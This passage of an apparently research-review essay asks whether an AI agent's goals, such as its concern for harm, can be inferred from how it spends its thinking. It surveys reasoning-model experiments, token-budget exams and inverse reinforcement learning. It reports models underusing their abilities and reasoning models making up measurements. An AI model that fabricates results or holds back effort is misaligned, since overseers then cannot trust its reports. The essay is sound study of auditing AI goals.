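| 1.7 billion | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 0.21 |
| 4 billion | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 0.40 |
| 8 billion | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 0.56 |

The researchers also compared the probabilities each original model assigned to an answer in its two modes. By this measure, the largest model's new answers were more typical of thinking mode than its old answers in 94% of comparisons.

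A model could start to sound reflective but improve for another reason. To test this, Zhu and colleagues identified eight directions at each layer that best separate the original model's two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they reset its activity along these directions to the original model's values, which removed 75% of the improvement. Resetting eight directions chosen at random removed none of it, and resetting the eight along which activity varies most removed 22%. In the opposite test, giving the original model the trained model's values produced half of the improvement. Each condition involved only 180 answers, so each accuracy figure could be off by six or seven percentage points, but the difference between resetting the mode-separating directions and resetting random ones is large.

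The likely cause is the reward. When the original model answers the same question several times, its correct answers are slightly more typical of thinking mode than its wrong ones. Training reinforces whatever distinguishes the correct answers, including this difference. A single training update moved the model slightly toward thinking mode when it used the real rewards, and slightly away when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the answers to each question.

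Unlike the Sokoban network's rule for pausing, the switch between these modes has a known location, in the attention heads that carry information forward from earlier text. In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers stopped the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block from reading it. This alone gave a shift of 0.78, compared with 0.03 when they blocked the same number of random heads. Much of the change from training passes through the same heads that attend most to the block.

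But Qwen3's developers had already given the model two modes, so reinforcement learning only had to change which one it used. The shift also reveals little about the model's goals, because a model will tend to think longer, whatever its goals, if training rewards right answers and longer thinking makes them more likely.

### Separating when to think from how

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the rule for when to use a skill from the skill itself. They compared reasoning models with their base models, the versions from before reasoning training. They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's activity that makes that model take such a step.

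In the main experiment, the base model wrote the answers while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two would have written different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to choose which kind of step to push the base model toward. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this method closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on three sets of math problems, although the researchers adjusted only about 5–12% of the tokens. For four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, it closed only 11%. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random for two of the first four models, the figure fell from about 77% to 20–28%.

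Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. Their experiment is good evidence that a rule for when to think can be learned without learning new ways to think. It doesn't show that the rule is a separate part of the network, because a complete reasoning model supplies the rule. That model also knows math, so prompting the base model to check its work just before a mistake may pass on some of that knowledge along with the timing.

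Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a much smaller control, though only for the amount of thinking. A probe could predict how many tokens of reasoning a model would write from its activity just before it began to reason, with a correlation of 0.84. Subtracting the model's average activity on easy math problems from its average on harder ones gave almost the same direction at every level of difficulty. Adding this direction to the model's activity made the reasoning longer and subtracting it made it shorter, while the length of the final answer stayed the same. The direction works partly by changing how likely the model is to write the marker that ends its reasoning.

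Researchers can find and adjust this part of a deliberation policy. But they found it by comparing hard problems with easy ones, and it controls how long the model thinks, not what it thinks about. An agent that cares about harm and one that doesn't could have the same setting and spend the time on different questions.

### What would count as a separate policy

A version of Sokoban could test whether a network's goals affect when it pauses to think. Some squares would contain plants, which boxes crush. Researchers would train two networks on the same levels, but only the first would lose points for crushing plants. They would use probes to confirm that both networks represent where the plants are, and compare equally hard levels with and without plants so that difficulty can't explain any difference in pausing.

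A separable deliberation policy would be a component that passes three tests. First, its activity would predict whether a network is about to examine a route for plants. Second, copying it from the first network into the second would make the second network examine routes for plants, even though that network would still give crushed plants no weight when choosing between routes. Third, changing that weight without changing the component would affect which route a network chose, but not which routes it examined.

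If the copied component had no effect until researchers also changed the weight on plants, the network's attention to plants would depend on its goal. Developers would then do better to look for the goal. If every edit that changed what a network examined also changed how it weighed the routes, the same parts of the network would produce both its goal and its deliberation policy, and developers couldn't correct one without altering the other.

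## Do models think harder about what is worth more?

Reasoning models usually think longer about harder problems. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, essentially every model used more tokens on harder questions. But a harder question isn't always worth more. If an agent's goals influence how it decides what to think about, then among equally hard questions it should spend longest on those where a right answer is worth most.

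Suppose an agent has two equally hard questions, worth 12 points and 4 points, and its chance of solving either after t thousand tokens is 1 − e^(−t). It does best when one more token would add the same expected score to either question:

12e^(−t₁) = 4e^(−t₂), so t₁ − t₂ = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

With 4,000 tokens, the agent should spend about 2,550 on the first question and 1,450 on the second. That raises its expected score by only 2% over an equal split. With 1,000 tokens, it should spend all of them on the first question, which raises its expected score by 20%. So the best place to look for an effect of stakes is in tasks with a small token budget.

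### People look where the stakes are

Psychologists can't watch a person plan, so they built a game in which people plan by clicking a mouse. Players guide a cartoon spider through a web in which every circle hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They can click on a circle to see what it holds, but each click takes three seconds. They can stop clicking at any time and choose a route of three moves. Every two points earn them a cent. On average, the 95 people in the first experiment scored 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random.

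In a later version with 291 people, the first circle on a route in some webs held at most 2 points and the last held 9 or 18, and players knew this. In these webs, they usually clicked on a last circle first. When all circles had the same range of values, they usually began at the start of a route, although an ideal planner would have no reason to prefer the first circle to the second. People therefore had a habit of planning forward, but dropped it when the stakes were higher at the end of the route. Difficulty can't explain the change, since every click took three seconds.

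Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) studied thinking time outside the laboratory in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, which analyzed about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking in each position. If the move that looks best at a glance gives a 50% chance of winning, and a deep search finds one that gives 70%, the gain is 20 percentage points.

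In ten-minute games, players took about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games the difference was 0.67 seconds, the same share of the starting time. Stronger players' times followed the benefit somewhat more closely.

Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they think, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player could expect, given how unreliable first impressions of moves are. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer when several moves looked about equally good, even if their first choice turned out to be the best one.

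Players followed the theory less closely in how they adjusted to the time they had left. Win rates implied that they should move faster and faster as their clocks ran down, but they moved slowest in the middle of their allotted time. The chess result also doesn't separate stakes from difficulty, because a position in which thinking helps may simply look harder. The spider game is better evidence that people think more when they have more to gain or lose.

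### One token budget for a whole exam

The most direct test on language models is *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 5, 10 or 20 math questions at once, with each question's points printed beside it. In the prompt, the researchers stated a total budget of reasoning tokens and told the model to maximize its score. The model could take the questions in any order, skip some or return to them. When it had finished reasoning or run out of tokens, the researchers asked for its answers separately, so writing them didn't use up the budget.

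They tested seven models: two versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, three sizes of Qwen3, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4. Stronger models were available in August 2026, and none of the seven came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The results are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The correlation between tokens and points would be 1 if a model always used more tokens on questions worth more points, and about 0 if the points had no effect on how many tokens it used.

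| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The first row comes from exams in which each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15. In the other rows, every question was worth 10 points. Models mostly took the questions in order and did less and less work on later ones. In the 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five questions.

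An ideal agent would match its thinking more closely to the points as more questions competed for the same budget. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.11, but almost all of the rise came from the Qwen models. It was −0.03 and 0.00 for the two DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest in the study.

### Packing the knapsack

Working from top to bottom is harmless if the first questions are as good a use of tokens as the rest. To check this, Fan and colleagues treated the exam as a knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit. A question's value is its points, v, and its weight, w, is the number of tokens needed to solve it. They estimated w by giving each model each question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. A question's value density is then

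δ = v/w if the model solved it separately, and 0 if it didn't

For example, a 12-point question that takes 6,000 tokens yields 2 points per thousand tokens, while a 5-point question that takes 1,000 tokens yields 5. A model short of tokens should start with the 5-point question.

The researchers compared the questions each model worked on with the same number of questions of the highest density. In ten-question exams with random points, sorted from easy to hard, the overlap was 59%, the same as random choice would give. The overlap with the first questions in the exam was 76%. Models also spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed when given them separately. Some of that waste is unavoidable, since a model can't always predict which questions it will fail.

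Telling the models to plan led them to work on more questions, but not to favor the ones worth more points. The added sentences were a reminder that questions differed in difficulty and an instruction to spend the budget wisely. In the 20-question exams, the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on rose from 40% to 54%. They spread their effort more evenly, and the correlation between the tokens they used on a question and its points fell from an already weak 0.16 to 0.08.

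One comparison suggests that models don't always ignore points. Fan and colleagues put the hardest questions first and changed only which questions earned the most. When the hard questions earned the most, Qwen3-32B mostly worked from the top down, and its order of work had a correlation of 0.55 with the order on the page. When the easy questions at the bottom earned the most, the model tended to start near the bottom, and the correlation was −0.25. For one of the R1-trained models, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.34. The better order may have been easier to notice in this case because the easiest questions also earned the most. The DeepSeek-V4 models still worked largely from the top, and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the same exam began with the easy questions.

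The researchers repeated the test with code, asking four of the models what short Python functions would return. The budget was 3,000 tokens, enough for about three typical questions. There were 20 questions with random point values, so the three most valuable would have been worth about 14 points each, against an average of 8. The models took the questions almost exactly in order (a correlation of 0.99), and the number of tokens they used on a question was almost unrelated to its points (a correlation of 0.02). Telling them to plan made little difference.

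### How much of its ability does a model use?

An earlier study measured effort against what a model can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three to five blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a typical reading is off by up to 10%. In a separate test, the researchers record how accurately the model can estimate a block's height when that is its only job. From this they work out how tall its towers would be if it took the same care, and calculate

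GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

If random towers average 15 cm, the model could manage 18 cm and it builds 17 cm, its score is about 0.67.

All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. That could be sensible, because a measurement is useful only if it might change which blocks the model picks. But most of the models built worse towers than they were capable of. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what it could have achieved.

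Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured effort only toward the goal in the prompt. Training may also have taught a model to be brief or to finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals instead. They had to leave out reasoning models because those models often made up their measurements.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. None of the five was a reasoning model. The models did the tasks in separate sessions. Their ratings correlated with the length of their answers at 0.18 to 0.30, and with another model's judgment of the effort in those answers at 0.31 to 0.44.

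These links are weak evidence that the ratings measure a willingness to work. The type of task explained about two-thirds of the variation in the ratings, which were high for coding and low for counting to a billion. Some types of task also need longer answers than others.

A more informative test keeps the task the same and changes what comes before it. When Nahum and colleagues promised $1,000 for success, models reported more motivation and chose that task more often, but the effect on their effort varied by model. A threatened loss of money lengthened their answers more consistently. Calling the task futile reduced both effort and answer length, but that message included "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction.

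### Poor budgeting or indifference?

A model could have a high score as its goal and still be bad at budgeting its tokens. The exam prompt gave the total number of tokens but no running count of tokens used. Newer studies suggest that budgeting is difficult even for stronger models.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models, both frontier and open. Before starting, each model had to commit to a plan that listed which problems it would attempt, in what order and with how many tokens. The researchers scored each plan using the model's own record on the same problems. The plans fell well short of the best possible ones, and did worse when the token limits were binding, so that a model that set aside 2,000 tokens for a problem that took 2,100 got nothing for it. Models misjudged their token budgets even when the list contained only problems they had already solved. In the standard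 prompt every problem is worth one point, so these errors are about how many tokens a problem needs and whether the model can solve it, not about how much the problem is worth.

Frontier models also do better when a separate process decides what to work on. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a controller that reviews progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the work. They tested it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a benchmark in which models reconstruct computer programs, GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of tests with the controller, and 63.7% when it chose each next step in a single call with the same budget. The task and the underlying model were the same, so the lower score came from how the system organized its work, not from a different goal. The controller also changed how the system stored earlier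 results, which may account for part of the gain.

Training may help too. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip a problem and save its tokens for later ones.

### Two readings of the exam

Apart from poor budgeting, there are two possible explanations for the exam results. The first is that a model allocates its thinking by habit, working on whatever comes next because it learned to work that way, whatever its goals are. Training on one question at a time could easily produce this habit, since the questions never compete for tokens. Thinking time would then be poor evidence of a model's goals, even for things the model does care about.

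On the second reading, a model does think harder about what it cares about, but it doesn't care about points in a prompt. A student might ignore the marks on a practice exam and still think hard about which job to take. Similarly, a model could care about getting answers right but not about how many points each question is worth.

The exams in which every question was worth 10 points count against that version of the second reading. A model that only wanted right answers should have favored questions it could solve with few tokens, but the overlap with those questions was 47%, slightly below the 53% expected by chance. The measure may understate the overlap, since it generally leaves out questions that a model dealt with in under 200 tokens. Even so, habit or poor budgeting can explain why the models failed to look for easy successes, and indifference to points can't.

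The closest thing to a direct test of the second reading uses outcomes that the models prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as two government policies or lives saved in two countries. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94% accuracy. They then gave each model writing and translation tasks framed as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

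Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models were capable of doing better, since urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time and helped reliably in 25 of the 28.

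If caring about an outcome means working harder for it, then a model's choices between outcomes don't reveal what it cares about. But Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of the work, and a model might think longer without writing a better essay. The consequences in the prompt also sometimes mattered. When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. The researchers had picked causes that models were probably trained to avoid, so the low win rate may be a learned reaction to harmful requests.

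Other tests of promised rewards mostly had similar results. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7 among other models, found that telling models they would be graded had no effect in the four tasks where it tried this, unless the task's payoffs also changed. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), promises of money left accuracy about the same. The paper argues that a language model has no effort to adjust, because every query sets off the same fixed process. That can't be the whole explanation for reasoning models, whose thinking varies in length.

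### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would give the exam stakes that the model has already shown it cares about. Researchers would first look for outcomes the model makes sacrifices for, such as losing points or doing extra work. They couldn't use its thinking time to identify these outcomes, because that would make the second reading true by definition. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests some candidates. In its gambles, a model's winnings determine how many extra GPU cores it gets for future tasks, how strongly its later responses are steered toward helpfulness, or how much money a person receives.

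The researchers would then write exams of equally hard questions in random order, with a tight token limit. In one version, each right answer would earn points. In another, each right answer would bring about an outcome that the model had given up either a lot or very little to get. A third version would tell the model which questions to use most of its tokens on. If the model couldn't follow that instruction, the researchers would learn nothing about its goals from the test. If it could, and its thinking followed the outcomes but not the points, the second reading would be right. If its thinking followed neither, habit would be the better explanation.

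Some apparent concern for stakes could be habit. A model may have learned to check its work whenever a question mentions medicine. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behavior by changing how much an outcome matters, since habits are slow to respond. Researchers could give a model the same calculation twice, once as a child's dose of medicine and once as a quantity of paint, and see whether it checks the dose more carefully. If it does, they could tell it that a pharmacist has already confirmed the dose and nobody will use its answer. The extra checking should then stop if the model was thinking about the child, but continue if it was reacting to the word "dose".

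## Can goals be inferred from how long an agent thinks?

A model that ignores how many points each exam question is worth may not care about points, or may be bad at budgeting its tokens. Observers face this ambiguity whenever they infer an agent's goals from its thinking. The harm-check example, in which an agent can spend resources to find out whether a plan would hurt a third party, is simple enough that we can calculate how much observers could learn about the agent's goals.

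### Working backward from one check

With a 10% chance of harm, the check is worth 5w − 0.2 to an agent whose weight on harm, w, is between 0.04 and 0.4. An agent that pays c for the check must therefore have

w > (c + 0.2)/5

At a cost of 1, this equals the threshold of 0.24 found earlier. From one decision about thinking, the observer learns which side of the threshold the agent is on, without seeing any plan. But this inference has three limits, even if the agent calculates perfectly.

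All weights from 0.4 upward look alike, but the differences could matter a great deal. An agent with a weight of 0.4 would knowingly cause a harm of 50 for any gain above 20, while one with a weight of 10 would do so only for a gain above 500.

Multiplying an agent's utilities and costs by the same number doesn't change what it does or how much it wants each thing relative to the others. But an observer usually measures thinking in seconds or tokens and doesn't know what these cost the agent. Suppose the agent runs the check, which takes ten seconds. Its weight is above 0.14 if ten seconds cost the agent 0.5, and above 0.34 if they cost 1.5.

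The agent may also have different beliefs from the observer. An agent with w = 1 that puts the chance of harm at 1% gains 0.48 from the check, so it will skip the check at a cost of 0.5, as an indifferent agent would. An observer who assumes the agent puts the chance at 10% would wrongly conclude that w is at most 0.14. An agent that expects harm may skip the check too. If it has w = 1 and puts the chance at 60%, it gains 0.8 from the check, so at a cost of 1 it takes the safe plan without checking. An observer could then infer its concern about harm from its choice of plan, but not from how long it thought.

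If q is the chance of harm that the agent believes in, an agent that would otherwise take the risky plan runs the check when

w > (2 + c/q)/50

Each decision gives the observer one inequality with three unknowns: the agent's weight, its cost of thinking and its belief.

### Any goal fits any behavior

So far the observer has known that the agent applies the value-of-computation formula correctly. Without that knowledge the problem is much worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function, meaning what it is trying to achieve, from its behavior. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behavior and contains all the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the resulting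 policy π, where

p(R) = π

For any reward and any policy, some planner produces the policy when given the reward, because a planner could ignore its reward and always produce that policy. So an agent that skips the harm check might be a good planner that doesn't care about harm, or it might care very much about harm but be bad at knowing when to check.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior may not reveal its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the agent wants nothing and follows its policy anyway. Another is that it wants to do exactly what it does, so it never makes a mistake.

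Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An agent that checks its plans for harm could therefore want to cause harm and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve it. This description is almost as short as the one in which the agent wants to avoid harm and acts accordingly, because it adds only two minus signs, one to the agent's goal and one to its way of planning.

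Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable account of a human is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to record how strong each bias is. This argument is weaker for a simple machine, which can be described briefly by the value-of-computation formula and a weight on harm. However, the reversed explanation is just as short.

Watching the agent in more situations doesn't solve the problem, and neither does watching it think, if thinking is just more behavior. In the decision process that Hay and colleagues defined, each computation is an action, so the theorem applies to a deliberation policy as it does to any other policy. Researchers who can look inside a network have evidence that the theorem doesn't cover, because the network's inner workings may reveal how it plans.

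Otherwise, the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as roughly rational or which goals are likely, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Resource-rational analysis offers one such assumption, that a mind uses its limited computing power well. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory explain many human biases as efficient in the environment where people evolved. But they think this would be extremely hard in practice, and it would require assuming that people's goals are roughly evolution's, which they are not. Researchers at least know an AI's training environment, but they would still have to assume that the AI's goals match its training reward, which is often what they want to find out.

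### Changing the stakes

If the observer is willing to assume that an agent weighs benefits against costs, varying the stakes can reveal more than a single check. Let h be the size of the possible harm, which was 50 above. As long as the agent would take the risky plan without checking, the most it will pay for the check is

c* = q(hw − 2)

where the 2 is the risky plan's advantage in payoff. Consider two agents. The first has w = 1 and puts the chance of harm at 1%. The second has w = 0.136 and puts it at 10%. At h = 50 both will pay up to 0.48, so no price could tell them apart. At h = 100 the first will pay up to 0.98 and the second up to 1.16.

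It is even more useful to measure how the longest check an agent will accept changes when the harm doubles. It grows by a factor of about 2.04 for the first agent and 2.42 for the second. This factor depends only on w, because the agent's belief about the chance of harm and the value it places on a second of thought cancel out. An observer could therefore estimate the weight without knowing the value the agent places on a second. The method works poorly for large weights. An agent with w = 10 has a factor of 2.004, so an observer would need very precise measurements to distinguish it from the agent with w = 1.

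Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop a general method of this kind for agents that gather evidence until they decide to stop. In several environments where mistakes carry different penalties, the observer knows the true answer and the agent's final decision, but not the evidence. The agent's evidence must be equally reliable and take the same resources to gather in every environment.

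The method first tests whether the agent stops optimally, by looking for a set of costs under which the agent's strategy in each environment was at least as good there as the strategies it used in the others. If no such costs exist, the agent isn't stopping optimally, and the observer should not infer goals by assuming that it is. Usually, when one set of costs fits, many do, so the result is a range of costs that shrinks as the observer adds environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes similar inequalities that give ranges for both an agent's utility and its cost of acquiring information.

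Some researchers have begun to apply such methods to language models. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) estimates the models' utilities by treating them as agents that choose how much information to acquire when acquiring it takes effort. It justifies this partly by comparing attention in a neural network to economists' theory of limited attention. That similarity is only weak evidence that a model weighs the effort of thinking, so the consistency test matters more here. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) represents the remaining ambiguity as a probability distribution over the rewards a model might be pursuing, instead of picking one.

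### Inferring how far an agent plans

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that agents choose good actions more often than bad ones, with random errors. In this model, called the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. The probability doesn't depend on how hard it was to discover that the action was good.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates a weakness of the random-error model with an agent in a maze. The agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but chooses the blue star when the orange one takes a longer search to find. The random-error model can't explain this switch if the paths are equally long. A better explanation is that the agent prefers orange but can look only a few steps ahead.

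Jacob and colleagues therefore estimate an agent's goals and its planning budget together. They assume a search procedure that can stop after any number of steps and still suggest an action. For each possible budget, they calculate how likely the agent would be to act as it did, then look for the goals and budgets that best fit all its actions. The computation is manageable because running the search to the longest budget also produces the results for all the shorter ones.

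Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The method predicted the agents' next moves 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the random-error model. It recovered the planning budgets almost perfectly, and they suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from the rewards it inferred. Even with exactly the right model of how the agents planned, the method inferred their planning budgets more accurately than their goals.

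The tests on people provide little evidence about goals. In chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wants to win and inferred only the budgets. The budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as expected if they measure planning. But the method predicted moves only slightly better than an existing one, with 44.17% accuracy compared with 43.77%. Jacob and colleagues also studied a game where one player describes a color so that another can pick it out. They inferred that the weakest players describe the color literally, while stronger ones partly anticipate how the listener will understand them. The method's predictions were again about as accurate as those of the random-error model.

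*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) focuses on inferring an agent's goals. The agent searches for a while, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again from wherever it ends up. The observer keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and after each move gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. For example, an agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, then gets stuck at a second door that needs another key. A perfect planner would never do this, but the observer can still infer that the agent wanted the blue gem.

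They compared the method with a standard one that assumes random errors in acting. The figures below show how often each picked the right goal after seeing three-quarters of an agent's moves:

| Task | Possible goals | Partial-planning method | Standard method | Standard method, given the agents' paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
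| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did badly in the three larger tasks mostly because it couldn't finish its calculations. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the paths in advance, it was more accurate than the new method at this stage, though no real observer would have that help. A small comparison with people provides better evidence for the partial-planning assumption. Eight people guessed the agent's goal at various points along ten paths, six of which involved detours or failures. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with the standard method's.

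Both approaches depend on knowing roughly how the agent plans. When the agents in the block task used a cruder rule of thumb than the observer assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The method did better on paths produced by five people, identifying the right goal 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task. But the observer always had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. If an AI's real goal is missing from the list, a method like this will still select one of the listed goals.

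Theoretical work gives further reason for caution. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when an observer's model of how goals produce behavior is slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that for a very wide class of such models, even arbitrarily small errors can make the inferred reward unreliable. The errors might be in the observed behavior, or in the observer's assumptions about how much the agent values later rewards or how its environment works. These results concern what an observer can guarantee, so they don't rule out success in particular cases such as the gem task.

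### What people learn from hesitation

People also judge each other by how long they take to decide. Economists and psychologists have studied this mainly with choices between options in full view, where a slow choice tends to mean the options are about equally attractive. One explanation is that people accumulate evidence until it clearly favors one option, which takes longer when the options are similarly attractive. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this idea to train AI systems on human preferences, treating faster choices as signs of stronger preferences.

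In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can infer others' preferences from how long they take to decide. They recorded 16 people, called dictators, choosing between two ways to divide points with someone else. Another 46 people then watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated what share the dictator would ideally keep. These observers always saw the two options. Depending on the dictator, they also saw the choices, the time each choice took, both or neither.

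Hesitation is informative here because it depends on both the options and the person. Suppose one dictator would ideally keep 60% of the points and another 90%. If each must choose between keeping 50% and 70%, the first hesitates because the two options are equally far from their ideal, while the second quickly takes 70%. If the options are 85% and 95%, the second hesitates and the first quickly takes 85%. Response times over several decisions can therefore reveal a dictator's ideal share, though a single response time can't.

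| What observers saw besides the options | Correlation between their final estimates and the true preferences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 (not statistically significant) |
| Decision times | 0.41 |
| Choices | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.84 |

Observers learned something from decision speed alone, but much less than from choices, and speed added nothing once they could see the choices. The recordings contained more information than the observers used. When a computer model was fitted only to a dictator's decision times, its estimates of the dictator's preferences closely matched those fitted to the choices, with a correlation of 0.83.

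In theory, decision times can also reveal information about preferences that choices alone do not. *Time will tell* (2018) gives conditions under which decision times identify someone's preferences when the choices are too noisy to identify them without further assumptions. The method requires a stable relationship between decision speed and strength of preference.

### Fast and generous, or fast and selfish?

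Some psychologists have gone further and argued that fast decisions reveal people's intuitions. In one influential study, people who decided quickly gave more to a common pool, and the researchers took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) reply in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that speed may only reflect how close the options are in value. Most people will choose generosity quickly if an experiment makes it attractive, but the selfish choice will be faster if generosity is expensive.

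They demonstrated this by repeating the experiment with 175 people in groups of four. Each person received 40 units of money and decided how many to put into the pool. Every unit in the pool paid each group member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, and each person decided once at each rate.

| Payment to each member per unit contributed | Share contributed by the faster half | Share contributed by the slower half |
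|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

At the lowest rate, people who decided quickly were more selfish than those who decided slowly, and at the highest rate they were more generous. At the middle rate, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Since the same people took part at all three rates, an observer who knew only their speed could have reached opposite conclusions about how selfish they were, depending on the rate.

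A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Twenty-five people made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds on average and generous ones 3.1. But once Krajbich and colleagues accounted for how much each person preferred one option to the other, the difference disappeared. Selfish choices had been faster on average because people faced more decisions in which the selfish option was clearly better for them.

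This is consistent with the finding that observers can learn from hesitation, because Bavard's observers could see both options and so could work out what a slow decision meant. Decision speed depends on how close the options are, which makes it useful to those observers but is also why Krajbich and colleagues call it misleading. An observer who doesn't know the options can't tell whether a decision was slow because they were close or for some other reason.

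### Helping without checking the cost

The studies of hesitation measure how long people think. Another experiment measured what people choose to find out, which is closer to the harm check. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports five online experiments with 13,073 people. In the first, participants read about someone who had entrusted all their money to a partner and received nothing back. Participants had 10 pence of their own and could use it to help the victim. Helping cost between zero and 10 pence, and they could check the price before deciding.

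Afterwards, another person decided how much money to entrust to the participant. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the participant chose what share to return. Helpers who hadn't checked the price returned more (48.7%) than those who had (43.5%), so not checking was a sign of trustworthiness.

The value of computation explains why. Suppose the price of helping seems equally likely to be anything up to 10 pence. If helping is worth 6 pence to someone, knowing the price is worth 0.8 pence to them, because they would rather not help if it were above 6. If helping is worth 9 pence to them, knowing the price is worth only 0.05 pence, and if helping is worth 10 pence or more, knowing the price is worth nothing. The most committed helpers therefore have no reason to look at the price. People who hardly care about the victim also have little reason to look, but they don't help.

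Skipping a question can therefore be a good sign or a bad one. Someone who doesn't ask what they might lose by helping probably cares about the person who needs help, while someone who doesn't ask whether their plan will hurt anyone probably doesn't care about the people it might hurt. Both could think for the same length of time, so an observer has to know which question each of them skipped.

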